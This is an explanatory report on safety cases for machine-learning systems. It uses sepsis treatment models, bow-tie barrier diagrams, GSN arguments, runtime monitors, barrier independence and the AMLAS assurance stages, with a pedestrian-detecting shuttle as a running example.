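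$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}},\, 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0).$$

$Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the network's estimate of the future reward from giving treatment $a$ to a patient in state $s$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The first term is the error in that estimate. The second, already in the original model, discourages very large estimates. The third term is new. It is zero until $V_{\text{change}}$, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, exceeds 0.75, and then it grows with the excess. The engineers choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to set how much each penalty matters.

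The penalty misses some large dose changes. The model has only five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The penalty and the test both catch a move between the lowest and highest levels, which is a change of 0.786. But they both miss a move from 0.04 to 0.786, because the change of 0.746 is just below the 0.75 threshold, even though the dose rises almost twentyfold and ends well above the level that doctors consider high. Some of the improvement from 756 patients to 170 could therefore come from changes that now fall just below the threshold. Jia also plots the largest change for every patient and finds the retrained model's changes much more reasonable, but gives counts only for the 0.75 threshold.

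Jia and colleagues conclude that the retrained model meets R0. The improvement is large, with the number of patients with a dangerous jump down by 77.5% and the excess over the doctors' number down from 696 to 110. But R0 requires a rate "close to" clinician practice without defining "close", and the retrained model's 170 patients are nearly three times the doctors' 60. Because nobody set a limit before the test, a reviewer cannot tell what result would have counted as a failure. A limit such as "no more than 4% of patients" would have made the result clear, and the retrained model would have exceeded it.

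Even equal rates would not show that the model is as safe as the doctors. The doctors may have had good reason for their 60 jumps, such as a patient's sudden collapse, and the study does not report whether the model's 170 patients include those 60. The four-hour steps also complicate the comparison, because a doctor who raised the dose in ten small stages over four hours could appear in the data to have made one sudden change, even though the drug acts within minutes. The authors found the fault and checked the repair on the same 2,160 patients, so repeating the test on new patients would be useful.

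### What the policy values mean

The last column of the table estimates how well patients would do under each policy. It would have been unethical to try the model on patients to find out. Instead, Jia used the records to build a statistical model of how patients respond to treatment, and calculated the rewards each learned policy would earn if patients responded in that way. The value of a policy is

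$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. For the clinician policy, the figure is an average over the rewards in the records.

On these figures, the original model was 3.74 points better than the doctors and the retrained one only 0.91 better. The safety changes therefore removed about three quarters of the model's estimated advantage. That loss may be acceptable, but Jia gives no margin of error, so the remaining 0.91 could easily be noise. If the model is no better than their unaided judgement, doctors have little reason to consult it.

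An average can also hide which patients get the worst advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a different sepsis model on 6,928 patients. Its overall value was 2.97 points above the doctors' (on a different scale from Jia's). Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 points below the doctors'. That estimate is too uncertain to show that the model was worse than the doctors for these patients, but the model's performance relative to the doctors was significantly lower for them than for other patients. Jia's values are not reported separately for complex and simple cases.

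### Two linked bow-ties

Jia and colleagues drew their diagrams in AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance-case tool. In the first bow-tie, which covers the model, the top event is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose, and the threats are causes 10 to 14. Three barriers separate the threats from this event: data preparation, design considerations and evaluation. For example, the threat of an unsuitable cost function has three controls, including the new penalty term. Two of the controls are under design considerations and one is under evaluation.

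The second bow-tie is about the patient. Its top event is that the patient receives a sudden change of dose. The threats include a kinked line and other faults at the bedside, and also the top event of the first diagram. Its barriers are:

- the infusion pump, which has an alarm;
- the clinicians and their training, with controls such as nurses going back to the doctor if they have a concern;
- interpretability, meaning information that helps the doctor judge the model's recommendation.

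The link lets a reader trace how an engineer's choice can affect a patient. An unsuitable cost function can lead the model to recommend a jump, which a doctor can accept and a nurse can then carry out. Engineers who looked only at the model's test results, or doctors who looked only at the ward, would see only part of this sequence.

All six barriers act before the dose changes suddenly, so none is a recovery barrier. Jia describes the second diagram as partial and may have left recovery barriers out for space, but the gap is important for a drug that acts within minutes. A nurse who sees the patient's blood pressure collapse and restores the previous dose could prevent most of the harm, and the published argument doesn't cover whether that would happen. CCPS might also question whether steps taken during training are barriers at all.

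### From G0 to the evidence

The top of the GSN argument is G0, the claim that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is "controlled". The path down to the evidence in the thesis version runs as follows:

1. G0 rests on G1, which makes the same claim for vasopressors alone, and on G2, which makes it for fluids.
2. G1 rests on G3, which claims that the sudden change of dose is controlled, and on G4, which covers the other vasopressor hazards.
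3. G3 rests on G5, which claims that the barriers are diverse and effective.
4. G5 rests on a goal for each barrier, except that data preparation comes under the goal for design. The design goal is G8, which claims that the model meets its requirements.
5. G8 rests on goals for each of R0 to R5. The goal for R0 is G26, and its solution, E13, cites the counts of 60, 756 and 170 patients.

In the thesis, Jia improved on the published article by adding G26, a goal under G8 claiming that the dose jumps had become rarer. The article's diagram showed which design steps the team had taken, but it had no such goal. Its G8 had goals only for R1 to R4, with R5 under a separate goal, and the dose counts were evidence for the "evaluation" barrier. G26 is the most important goal under G8, since the original model had supposedly met R1 to R5 and still produced dangerous jumps for 756 patients.

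The authors left G2 and G4 undeveloped, explaining that they wanted to show the method on one hazard. The argument therefore does not establish G0. It covers one of the six vasopressor dangers and none of the fluid ones. The other five vasopressor dangers matter even to someone who cares only about the sudden change, because the repair may have made them worse. The new penalty discourages the model from going straight from no vasopressor to the highest dose. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and the patient needs that dose at once, the retrained model may recommend too little. This danger belongs under G4, where there is no argument or test to rule it out.

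G5 is the claim that the barriers are diverse as well as effective, but the goals below it deal with one barrier at a time. None of them covers whether the barriers would fail for different reasons, and the study presents no evidence that they would. There is good reason to doubt it, because data preparation, design, evaluation and interpretability all use the same patient records, so one fault in those records could weaken all four.

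Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes a fault that could do this. Emory computer scientist Shengpu Tang and colleagues reviewed studies from the past decade that applied reinforcement learning to sepsis. The large majority, including their own, had slightly misaligned the times in the records, so the algorithm sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. If the test data have the same misalignment, they produce good results that hide the fault. In simulations, models with the fault recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Jia and colleagues published five years before this finding and do not report a check for the problem. Their model may or may not have the fault, and neither the bow-ties nor the GSN argument would help a reviewer find out.

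The evidence for the interpretability barrier does not address the top event. To see what drives the model's recommendations, the authors trained a simpler model to imitate it and ranked the features by how much the simpler model relied on them. A score for organ failure came first, and mean blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high, which makes medical sense. But the simpler model imitated only the choice of whether to give a vasopressor, treating all four non-zero doses as the same answer. A model could therefore produce the same ranking and still switch between 0.04 and 0.786 at every step. The ranking also describes the model's behaviour across all patients, whereas a doctor who sees a surprising recommendation needs to know why the model chose that dose for that patient.

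Jia describes no evidence for the two barriers that were there before the model (the clinicians and the infusion pump). The lack of evidence for the clinicians is more worrying, because they are the last check on a bad recommendation. An experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well this check might work. They gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases each, after a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the model, the figure would have been 31.8%, so they rejected or adjusted much of the poor advice. But unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw the recommendation also became more likely to choose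 exactly that treatment, and this shift was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. A safety case could use such figures to support only the claim that clinicians catch some bad advice.

The argument also lacks the claims about frequency that Denney and Pai's later rule would require. It has no goal stating how often lines kink or how often the model's input data are wrong, and it doesn't define "controlled" numerically. A reviewer who accepted every goal in the diagram would still not know how many patients per thousand to expect to be harmed.

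All the patient data come from one database, MIMIC-III. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment on prescribing, describes it as covering intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A British hospital today may use different equipment and give vasopressors differently. Jia and colleagues did not run a trial and do not claim that their analysis replaces one. They intend it to reduce risk before a pilot study. It was useful for that purpose because it found that a published model recommended dangerous jumps for a third of patients, and it removed most of those jumps.

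### A second sepsis model, with clearer limits

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, studied another reinforcement-learning model, the AI Clinician. It recommends the same two kinds of treatment, and some of the study's authors had built it. They followed AMLAS, the York method for assuring learned components. Their article contains neither a bow-tie nor a GSN diagram, but it specifies unsafe behaviour much more precisely than R0 does. Using expert opinion and earlier research, they defined four scenarios in which a decision counts as unsafe:

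| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| D | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

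Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

To retrain the model, the researchers changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a doctor in the training records had taken one of the unsafe decisions. They chose this penalty by trial and error. They then counted unsafe decisions across 984,269 data points. Doctors had taken 21,489, the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model recommended 18,929. The retrained model's total is 12% below the doctors', but the original model's was already more than 6% below. Retraining therefore removed only 1,150 unsafe recommendations, or about 6% of the original model's total. This is a far smaller change than the 77.5% in Jia's study, although the two counts measure different things.

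Unlike Jia, Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions in the same training data in which they had penalised them. The result therefore shows that the penalty changed what the model learned, but not that the model would behave as well with new patients.

The doctors' figures also raise doubts about the labels. In scenario A, doctors took the "unsafe" decision more than half the time. Either intensive-care doctors routinely neglect patients with very low blood pressure, or the definition includes many patients who did not need treatment. The authors' analysis points towards the second explanation, because doctors were more likely to leave the low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. The authors also expect that the data include some dying patients, despite efforts to exclude them, and some whose condition called for unusual treatment. Scenario A accounts for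 nearly three quarters of the doctors' unsafe decisions, so these doubts affect the overall result. A model that treated more scenario A patients would score better whether or not they benefited.

Festor and colleagues report that the retrained model is safer without a significant loss of performance. Its estimated value is 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. They point out that some drop was inevitable because the new reward subtracts points for unsafe decisions. More seriously, all three figures are estimates of how patients would have done under a policy their doctors did not follow. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, notes that newer sepsis models rely on the same kind of estimate and that reliable benchmarks of their performance are still hard to obtain. Festor and colleagues give this problem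 as their reason for not assessing whether patients did better after "safe" decisions.

Neither study tested for the other's main concern. None of the four scenarios compares one dose with the next, so the AI Clinician could avoid all of them and still recommend sudden jumps. Jia's test does not use the patient's blood pressure, so the retrained model could raise the dose smoothly in a patient whose pressure was already too high. Both studies also prepared their data in the same way as the original AI Clinician study, so an error in that process would affect both. A full safety case for either model would need both sets of tests, run on new patients, and an argument for why they are enough.

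### Later work on the two models

Jia's retrained model does not seem to have reached patients. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in health care, lists it and names clinical safety, real-time use and generalisation among the remaining concerns.

Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an official summary of a British study, sets out a plan to run the AI Clinician at two National Health Service trusts in "shadow mode", meaning that the doctors on duty would not see its recommendations. According to the trial record in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, the XP1 investigators instead showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians, and used the study to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety on current British patients. In the follow-up, XP2, the model is to run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

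The same group has also begun to study the doctor's part in the workflow. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, an experimenter playing the nurse and a screen showing an AI system's recommendations. An experiment like this could supply the evidence that Jia did not give for the goal about clinicians.

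XP2 could provide the first evidence of how the AI Clinician performs when doctors treating real patients can see its advice, though no results appear to be public yet. Syfrah lists the trial as an observational study. Without random assignment of patients to treatment with or without the model, it will be hard to tell whether the advice improves survival.

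## What counts as a barrier when a learned model is the source of danger?

The sepsis bow-ties show data preparation and design considerations as barriers, in the same kind of box as an infusion pump with an alarm. The pump's alarm responds to a fault while the patient is receiving the drug. A penalty in the cost function had its effect months earlier, when engineers trained the model, and cannot respond to anything at the bedside. Readers tend to count the boxes in a bow-tie, so it matters which measures are drawn as boxes.

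In an extreme example from CCPS, a drilling contractor's bow-tie for well control had 20 prevention and 32 mitigation "barriers". Under CCPS's rules, a threat usually has one to five barriers.

### What a barrier has to do

The rules come from the bow-tie handbook of September 2018, and CCPS has not replaced that first edition. CCPS calls it a "concept book", its category for techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has yet to agree. The tests are therefore advice, and most of the worked examples come from the process industries. A barrier has to be:

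- **Effective.** A prevention barrier must be able to stop its threat without help. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, explain that it has to be big enough, strong enough and fast enough.
- **Independent.** CCPS defines this as having no significant common mode of failure that would degrade two or more barriers on the same path at once. The barrier must also be independent of the threat it is there to stop.
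- **Auditable.** DNV GL and CGE, the consultancies whose staff wrote the handbook, explain this as having a means to check that the barrier works on demand.

Only active barriers have to detect, decide and act. A passive barrier, such as a blast wall, works by being there, and a continuous barrier, such as a ventilation system, runs all the time. Manton and colleagues say that for both types, the detecting and deciding took place in the designer's mind. They rank passive barriers as usually the strongest and barriers made up entirely of human actions as the weakest.

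A threat should also be specific enough for someone to choose a barrier against it. In *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) criticise a bow-tie for a fuel tank that lists "operator error" as a threat. They replace it with a flow of petrol larger than the space left in the tank, which an alarm or an automatic valve can stop. "Model error" is also too vague. "Daylight fades below the tested level" is a much better threat because an engineer can see from it what to measure.

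### Better training data and penalties

Suppose the shuttle's engineers add 50,000 photographs of people in dark clothing and retrain the pedestrian detector, which then misses half as many people. This halves the average risk, as would adding a barrier that works half the time. But retraining only makes misses rarer, and adds nothing to protect a person the detector still misses.

Treating retraining as a barrier can also lead an analyst to count it twice. In the sepsis study, retraining cut the share of patients with a dangerous dose jump from 35% to 8%, a reduction of 77.5%. An analyst might enter the 8% as the frequency of the threat, then add retraining as a barrier that stops 77.5% of jumps, and arrive at less than 2%. That figure is too low because the 8% already includes the reduction from retraining.

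It is still reasonable to draw such measures as barriers. Manton and colleagues list anti-corrosion paint as a passive barrier, although the paint does not detect rust or decide what to do about it. An engineer foresaw the rust and treated the steel, much as Jia and colleagues foresaw sharp dose changes and penalised them in training. A bow-tie without these measures would also omit most of what the developers did for safety.

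The penalty is more like staff training than paint. CCPS does not accept training as a barrier, although it influences many barriers, because a trained operator must still act to stop anything. Paint keeps water off the steel wherever it is intact, and an inspector can see where it has worn away. The penalty left 170 patients with a dangerous jump, and nobody can inspect the network's weights to find out which patients will be next.

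The best solution may be to draw a separate bow-tie for developing the model, as Jia and colleagues did, as long as nobody adds its barriers to those at the bedside. Evaluation can reasonably count as an active barrier in that bow-tie, because a test can detect that a model recommends dangerous jumps, someone can judge the result unacceptable, and the team can withhold the model. This requires a limit set in advance and a person with authority to block the release.

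### Runtime monitors

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the standard ways of arranging aircraft systems still work when one of the parts is a neural network. The simplest arrangement is a single channel, in which the network turns input into output with no other component alongside it, such as a runtime monitor to check it while it is in use. The network then has to meet the whole safety requirement, and there is no broadly accepted way to establish how often it fails. Fenn and colleagues think this arrangement is unlikely to be acceptable except where the safety requirements are minimal.

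The usual remedy is to pair the network with a simpler component. Aviation grades functions by development assurance level, from A, which requires the most rigorous development, to E. In a typical design, a simple level A monitor checks a complicated level C function and can cut off its output or mark it as invalid. This works for conventional software because a monitor that checks whether a number is within range is much easier to verify than the software that calculated the number.

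It is harder to decide what a monitor for a neural network should check. The monitor can compare the network's output with its input, but then it needs some way to tell whether the output follows from the input. A monitor that checks only the output avoids this problem, but then someone has to define a safe output without reference to what is in front of the camera. For the shuttle, "no pedestrian ahead" is a normal output, but it is dangerous when a pedestrian is there.

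The third option is a separate sensor that checks for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. The shuttle's light cut-out is one example, and Fenn and colleagues give a similar one for a vision system trained in good visibility. The separate sensor makes the monitor more independent, but it covers only conditions that the engineers have thought of. Supporters of a rival design, model-centred assurance, object that the main system will always have better perception than its monitors. They would give the monitors the same inputs as the main system, which provides more information but makes the monitors less independent.

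Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide monitoring between three kinds of "guard" in a set of safety-argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. An environment guard checks the surroundings, for example with a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone. A behaviour guard checks that values stay within their permitted ranges. A health guard checks the state of the model itself. One version of the health guard works as follows:

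1. Take the current input and find which of its features had the most influence on the model's output.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the input, changing the influential features most often.
3. Run the model on every copy, and take the share of copies that give the original answer as the confidence in that answer.

A low score shows that small changes can alter the model's answer, but a high-scoring answer may be stable and still wrong. If the shuttle's detector was not trained on images of people in wheelchairs, it may report an empty road for every copy of the image. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this guard cannot replace an environment guard, because unfamiliar inputs that resemble one another may all produce the same prediction.

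Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned models, as Fenn and colleagues point out. Such a monitor can fail the requirement to be independent of the threat, because if it was trained on the same data as the model, it may not recognise an input unlike anything in that data. Its average failure rate is a poor guide to the protection it gives against a particular threat. A monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar images in a test may catch almost every picture of fog but none of wheelchairs, and would then do nothing to protect a person in a wheelchair from the shuttle. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues use machine learning only in the sensor, not in the guards, which they want to be able to verify.

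### Conventional fallbacks

A monitor can detect a problem and decide that the output is unsafe, but something else has to act. Under CCPS's rules, a monitor and the fallback it switches to therefore count as one barrier. If the monitor recognises 95% of dangerous outputs, the fallback works 99% of the time, and the two fail independently, the barrier works on $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 94\%$ of demands. Either failure is enough to put people in danger, so drawing the monitor and fallback as separate boxes in a bow-tie would wrongly suggest that both have to fail.

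The table lists the main arrangements that Fenn and colleagues examine. Each must meet its own requirements to protect people from a faulty model.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | A monitor cuts off or invalidates a bad output | The monitor can tell when an output is bad; losing the function is tolerable |
| Backup | The model reports that it has failed, and a backup takes over | The model can recognise its own failures |
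| Runtime assurance | Trusted monitors switch control to a trusted alternative | The monitors detect every failure; no failure of the model can disable them |
| Input partitioning | Different channels handle different inputs | Inputs go to the right channel; each channel is correct for its share |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an estimate when the model reports high uncertainty | The model's report of its uncertainty is accurate |
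| Function modification | Software enlarges the box the model draws around an object | The model has detected the object |

The backup and value-overriding arrangements rely on the model's own confidence estimate, so neither helps when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. Function modification has a similar gap, because there is no bounding box to enlarge when the detector misses a pedestrian.

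Input partitioning does not provide redundancy, although it resembles it. Fenn and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks handle most situations and a conventional lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. The table does not take over if a network goes wrong in a situation assigned to it. They conclude that the system is effectively a single channel, so the networks need as much assurance as if they worked alone. The benefit of partitioning is that it saves memory and power.

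Runtime assurance is the most promising of these arrangements for a dangerous function. Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works in aviation, but they doubt that it transfers easily to neural networks. For the most critical functions, the network still has to reach level C, and the monitors have to detect all of its failures under all operating conditions. It is unclear whether either is feasible. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful about preventing the network's failures from disabling the monitor, which engineers can do by isolating the two.

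Camera images usually pass through software that crops or rescales them before they reach the network. The monitor may need the same preparation, but connecting it after this step can undermine its isolation from the network. A fault in the software could then corrupt the images sent to both, so the software would need the same level of assurance as the monitor.

The shuttle's lidar brake avoids most of these problems because it can detect, decide and act without the neural network. It does not need the detector to report a failure or a monitor to detect one, though it still uses the shuttle's ordinary brakes.

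Few functions have such a simple alternative. If a conventional system could do everything the model does, the company would have to explain why it needed the model. Most fallbacks therefore do less than the model. For example, a fallback might only park the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a guard that intervenes too often can make the wider system unsafe. A shuttle that parks whenever it detects a shadow will sometimes stop in the path of a cyclist, and the company's staff will be tempted to turn the guard off.

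### A human who must approve the output

A human approver can be an active barrier in CCPS's scheme, provided the person notices that the output is wrong, decides to reject it and can stop it from taking effect. Manton and colleagues accept a comparable barrier for the fuel tank, in which an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the flow. They treat the operator's failure to respond as a degradation factor, with four controls against it: the alarm is easy to see, the response is defined, the operator is fit for work, and the operator understands why the barrier matters. Each control can also weaken, so they draw a second bow-tie whose top event is the failure of the alarm-and-operator barrier.

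Approving a model's output is harder than answering an alarm. An operator answering an alarm already knows that something is wrong. A doctor reviewing a recommended dose has to detect any error as well as decide what to do, because a bad recommendation looks the same on the screen as a good one. This requires information from another source, such as the patient's current dose, and enough time to use it.

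Automation bias also undermines the doctor's independence, as the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians suggested. In an invented example, a doctor working alone chooses a dangerous dose in one case in 100, and so does the model. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. But if the doctor accepts half of the model's dangerous recommendations, a dangerous dose gets through in one case in 200. The doctor's error rate when working alone would not reveal how often they accept such recommendations.

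In the sepsis study's planned workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the model's. This is a good degradation control, although the doctor may still abandon a correct first choice. To audit the barrier, a hospital could add known bad recommendations to simulated cases and count how many the doctors reject. A record of 10,000 approvals would not show that the barrier works, because a doctor who never read the recommendations would produce the same record.

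### How barriers weaken

CCPS distinguishes a barrier's strength (how well it works as designed) from its condition (its state at a given time). Some companies scored barriers numerically but later abandoned the scores. CCPS prefers simple colours: green for effective, yellow for partially effective, red for not effective and white for no current information.

A barrier around a learned model should often be coloured white, because its condition is unknown. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a neural network that learns to give a confidence value with each output, and a monitor that acts when the value falls below a threshold. The value is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the tests after any change to the model. If the shuttle company updates its detector on Monday and repeats the tests on Friday, the monitor's condition is unknown for four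 days, even though its own code is unchanged.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that a monitor can also become out of date as sensors wear or the environment changes. For example, new buildings on the campus might cast shadows that were absent from the trials. CCPS recommends regular meetings to review whether the threats have changed, whether each barrier is working and whether it is safe to continue. An update to the shuttle's model should prompt the same review, even if no meeting is due.

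### What dependence does to the numbers

A bow-tie with two barriers on one line suggests that both have to fail before the event on the right can happen. The probability of this is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}).$$

Suppose each of two barriers fails on one demand in ten. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 100. If the second fails in half the cases in which the first does, both fail on one demand in 20, five times as often.

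As with the shuttle's worn brake pads, testing the two barriers separately would not show whether their failures are independent. A better test is to collect the cases in which the first barrier failed and try the second on those. Out of 1,000 demands, the first barrier fails on about 100. The second would fail on about 10 of those if the two were independent, and on about 50 in the dependent case.

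Dependence can also make improvements to a barrier useless. In the dependent case, half of the second barrier's failures coincide with failures of the first. Engineers could halve the second barrier's failure rate by eliminating the other half, but both barriers would still fail together on one demand in 20.

The same problem affects designs that combine several learned models. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9 (each detects 90% of the objects present), a majority vote has a recall of 0.991. They add that a safety case would need evidence that the sensors are independent or, more likely, that their dependence is limited. Suppose that none of the five can recognise 5% of objects, and that they miss other objects independently, just often enough to keep each sensor's recall at 0.9. The majority vote then misses about 5.1% of all objects,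 compared with 0.9% under full independence. Almost all of these misses are the unrecognisable objects, which additional sensors of the same kind would also miss.

Some shared difficulties are less damaging. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to reduce the accuracy of several sensors at once, but the sensors will probably make different mistakes, and a system that compares them can notice the disagreement. An object missing from the training data is more dangerous because the sensors may all miss it and so agree. The misaligned times in the sepsis records are a similar problem.

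Shared causes of failure can also be organisational. The conference abstract *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that safety culture and management can create dependence between barriers that engineers normally consider independent. For example, a company that cuts its maintenance budget may have a misaligned laser scanner and a dirty roof sensor at the same time.

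### Arguing for independence in GSN

The goal "the barriers are independent" is hard to support, because no two barriers on one vehicle are completely independent. CCPS asks only that there be no *significant* common mode of failure, which leaves the author to define "significant". A goal with a limit is easier to test. The table shows such a goal for the shuttle's light cut-out and lidar brake, assuming the company has given the lidar brake its own brakes, computer and power supply. The numbering continues from the shuttle argument, and G11 belongs under G2, next to the claim that the lidar brake works.

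| Goal | Claim | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| G11 | When the light cut-out has failed to stop the shuttle, the lidar brake fails on at most two demands in 100 | G12, G13, G14, G15 |
| G12 | No single part can disable both barriers | Solution: failure analysis confirming that the barriers have separate brakes, computers and power supplies |
| G13 | The team has identified the conditions that could defeat both barriers | Solution: record of the hazard study |
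| G14 | The lidar brake meets the limit in those conditions | Solution: report on trials in those conditions |
| G15 | A single maintenance error cannot disable both barriers | Solution: maintenance procedures and audit |

In the earlier figures, daylight fades too far on one trip in 100 and the light cut-out fails once in 100 calls. With those figures, the limit in G11 gives an injury on one trip in 500,000, whereas full independence would give one in a million. The company can compare the higher rate with its target without assuming that the barriers are independent.

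The trials for G14 have to reproduce the conditions that might make the light cut-out fail, because the same conditions could also impair the lidar brake. Low sun, for example, could give the roof sensor a bright reading while a pedestrian stands in deep shadow, and could also interfere with the lidar. Switching off the cut-out and testing the brake on an ordinary afternoon, without low sun, would miss this shared weakness.

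A reviewer should also be able to see the reasons for doubting G11. Bloomfield and colleagues record such reasons as defeaters in the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, and the current version of GSN can record counter-arguments too. One of their defeaters is that a sensor and its guard are not diverse enough. They suggest using different types of input data, running the guard on a different computer, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it when judging confidence. G11 uses the third approach.

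If the company replaced the lidar rule with a second neural network, the argument would need a further goal about how the two networks learned. The evidence for that goal would have to cover any photographs, labels and pre-trained components the networks shared, and include a test of the second network on the images the first one got wrong. Separate computers and different suppliers would not be enough, because both suppliers might have trained on the same public photographs.

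## What evidence can support a claim about a learned model?

The shuttle's light cut-out protects people only if the detector works whenever there is enough light for the shuttle to run, but no goal in the shuttle's argument covers this. The bow-tie needs another threat, in which the detector misses a pedestrian in good conditions, and the argument needs a matching goal under G4, next to the goals about fading light and mud. The new goal, G16, is that the detector fails to report a pedestrian in time in at most one encounter in 1,000, in tested light and with a clean lens. An encounter is one approach by the shuttle to one pedestrian in its path.

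For ordinary software, engineers could support such a goal partly by checking the code against a specification. But nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so the evidence has to come from how the engineers chose the data, how they trained the model and how it performs in tests.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Festor and colleagues followed for the AI Clinician, covers the part of a safety case about a learned component. York researchers issued it as guidance in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer account. Each stage of AMLAS comes with a GSN pattern, an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers collect the evidence as they develop the model, and they may return to an earlier stage if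 a test fails.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The description omits something that occurs in use |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable model requirements keep the intent of the safety requirements | Expert review; simulation | A model can reach the required score and still be dangerous |
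| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data requirements, with reasons and checks | Rare combinations of conditions are missing |
| 4. Learning | The model and the way the team developed it are suitable | Internal test results; development log | The team picks the best of many models on the same test data |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data the developers have not seen | Independent tests; mathematical proofs where feasible | The test cases do not match use |
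| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its safety requirements inside the real system | Integration tests; log of assumptions; monitoring | Conditions change after release |

The deployment stage has grown since the first version. Engineers now have to record their assumptions about the hardware and software that will run the model, then check the real platform against them. They also have to argue that they will notice and manage any failure of these assumptions during use.

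### Tracing G16 through the stages

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. They start from the number of signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, which might be set by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this number by the number of signs along those miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign.

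The shuttle's engineers can do the same. If the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop from 20 km/h on wet tarmac, "in time" in G16 means before the shuttle is within 10 metres of the pedestrian. The requirement does not mention neural networks because at this stage it should apply to any technology.

The engineers now need requirements they can measure on the model. Paterson and colleagues begin with three safety requirements for the stop-sign detector. It must find a sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace all three with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects, makes fewer false reports and draws more accurate boxes.

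The figures are illustrative, but they show how a safety requirement can be lost when engineers turn it into a model requirement. A detector that draws perfect boxes and never reports a false sign, but misses the real sign in 10% of frames, scores 0.90. It meets the model requirement but breaks the first safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to show that the chosen score guarantees the original requirements, and this check would reveal the problem here.

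Counting frames is also risky for the shuttle. A detector that finds people in 95% of frames might miss each person in one frame out of 20, which is harmless if the shuttle needs only a few good frames to brake. But it might instead miss one person in 20 in every frame they appear in, which is 50 times the limit in G16. The engineers should therefore count missed encounters. AMLAS also calls for a robustness requirement, so they add that the limit must hold across the tested range of light and for people of any height, in any clothing, on foot or in a wheelchair.

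The video data must come from the shuttle's type of camera, mounted at the same height, and the labels must mark the whole person even when a parked van hides half of the body. Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. Paterson and colleagues list six features that affect the stop-sign detector, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. They require data for every viable combination of these levels, of which there could be up to 1,728. In their example, the team has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones and then has to show that the synthetic rain looks enough like real rain.

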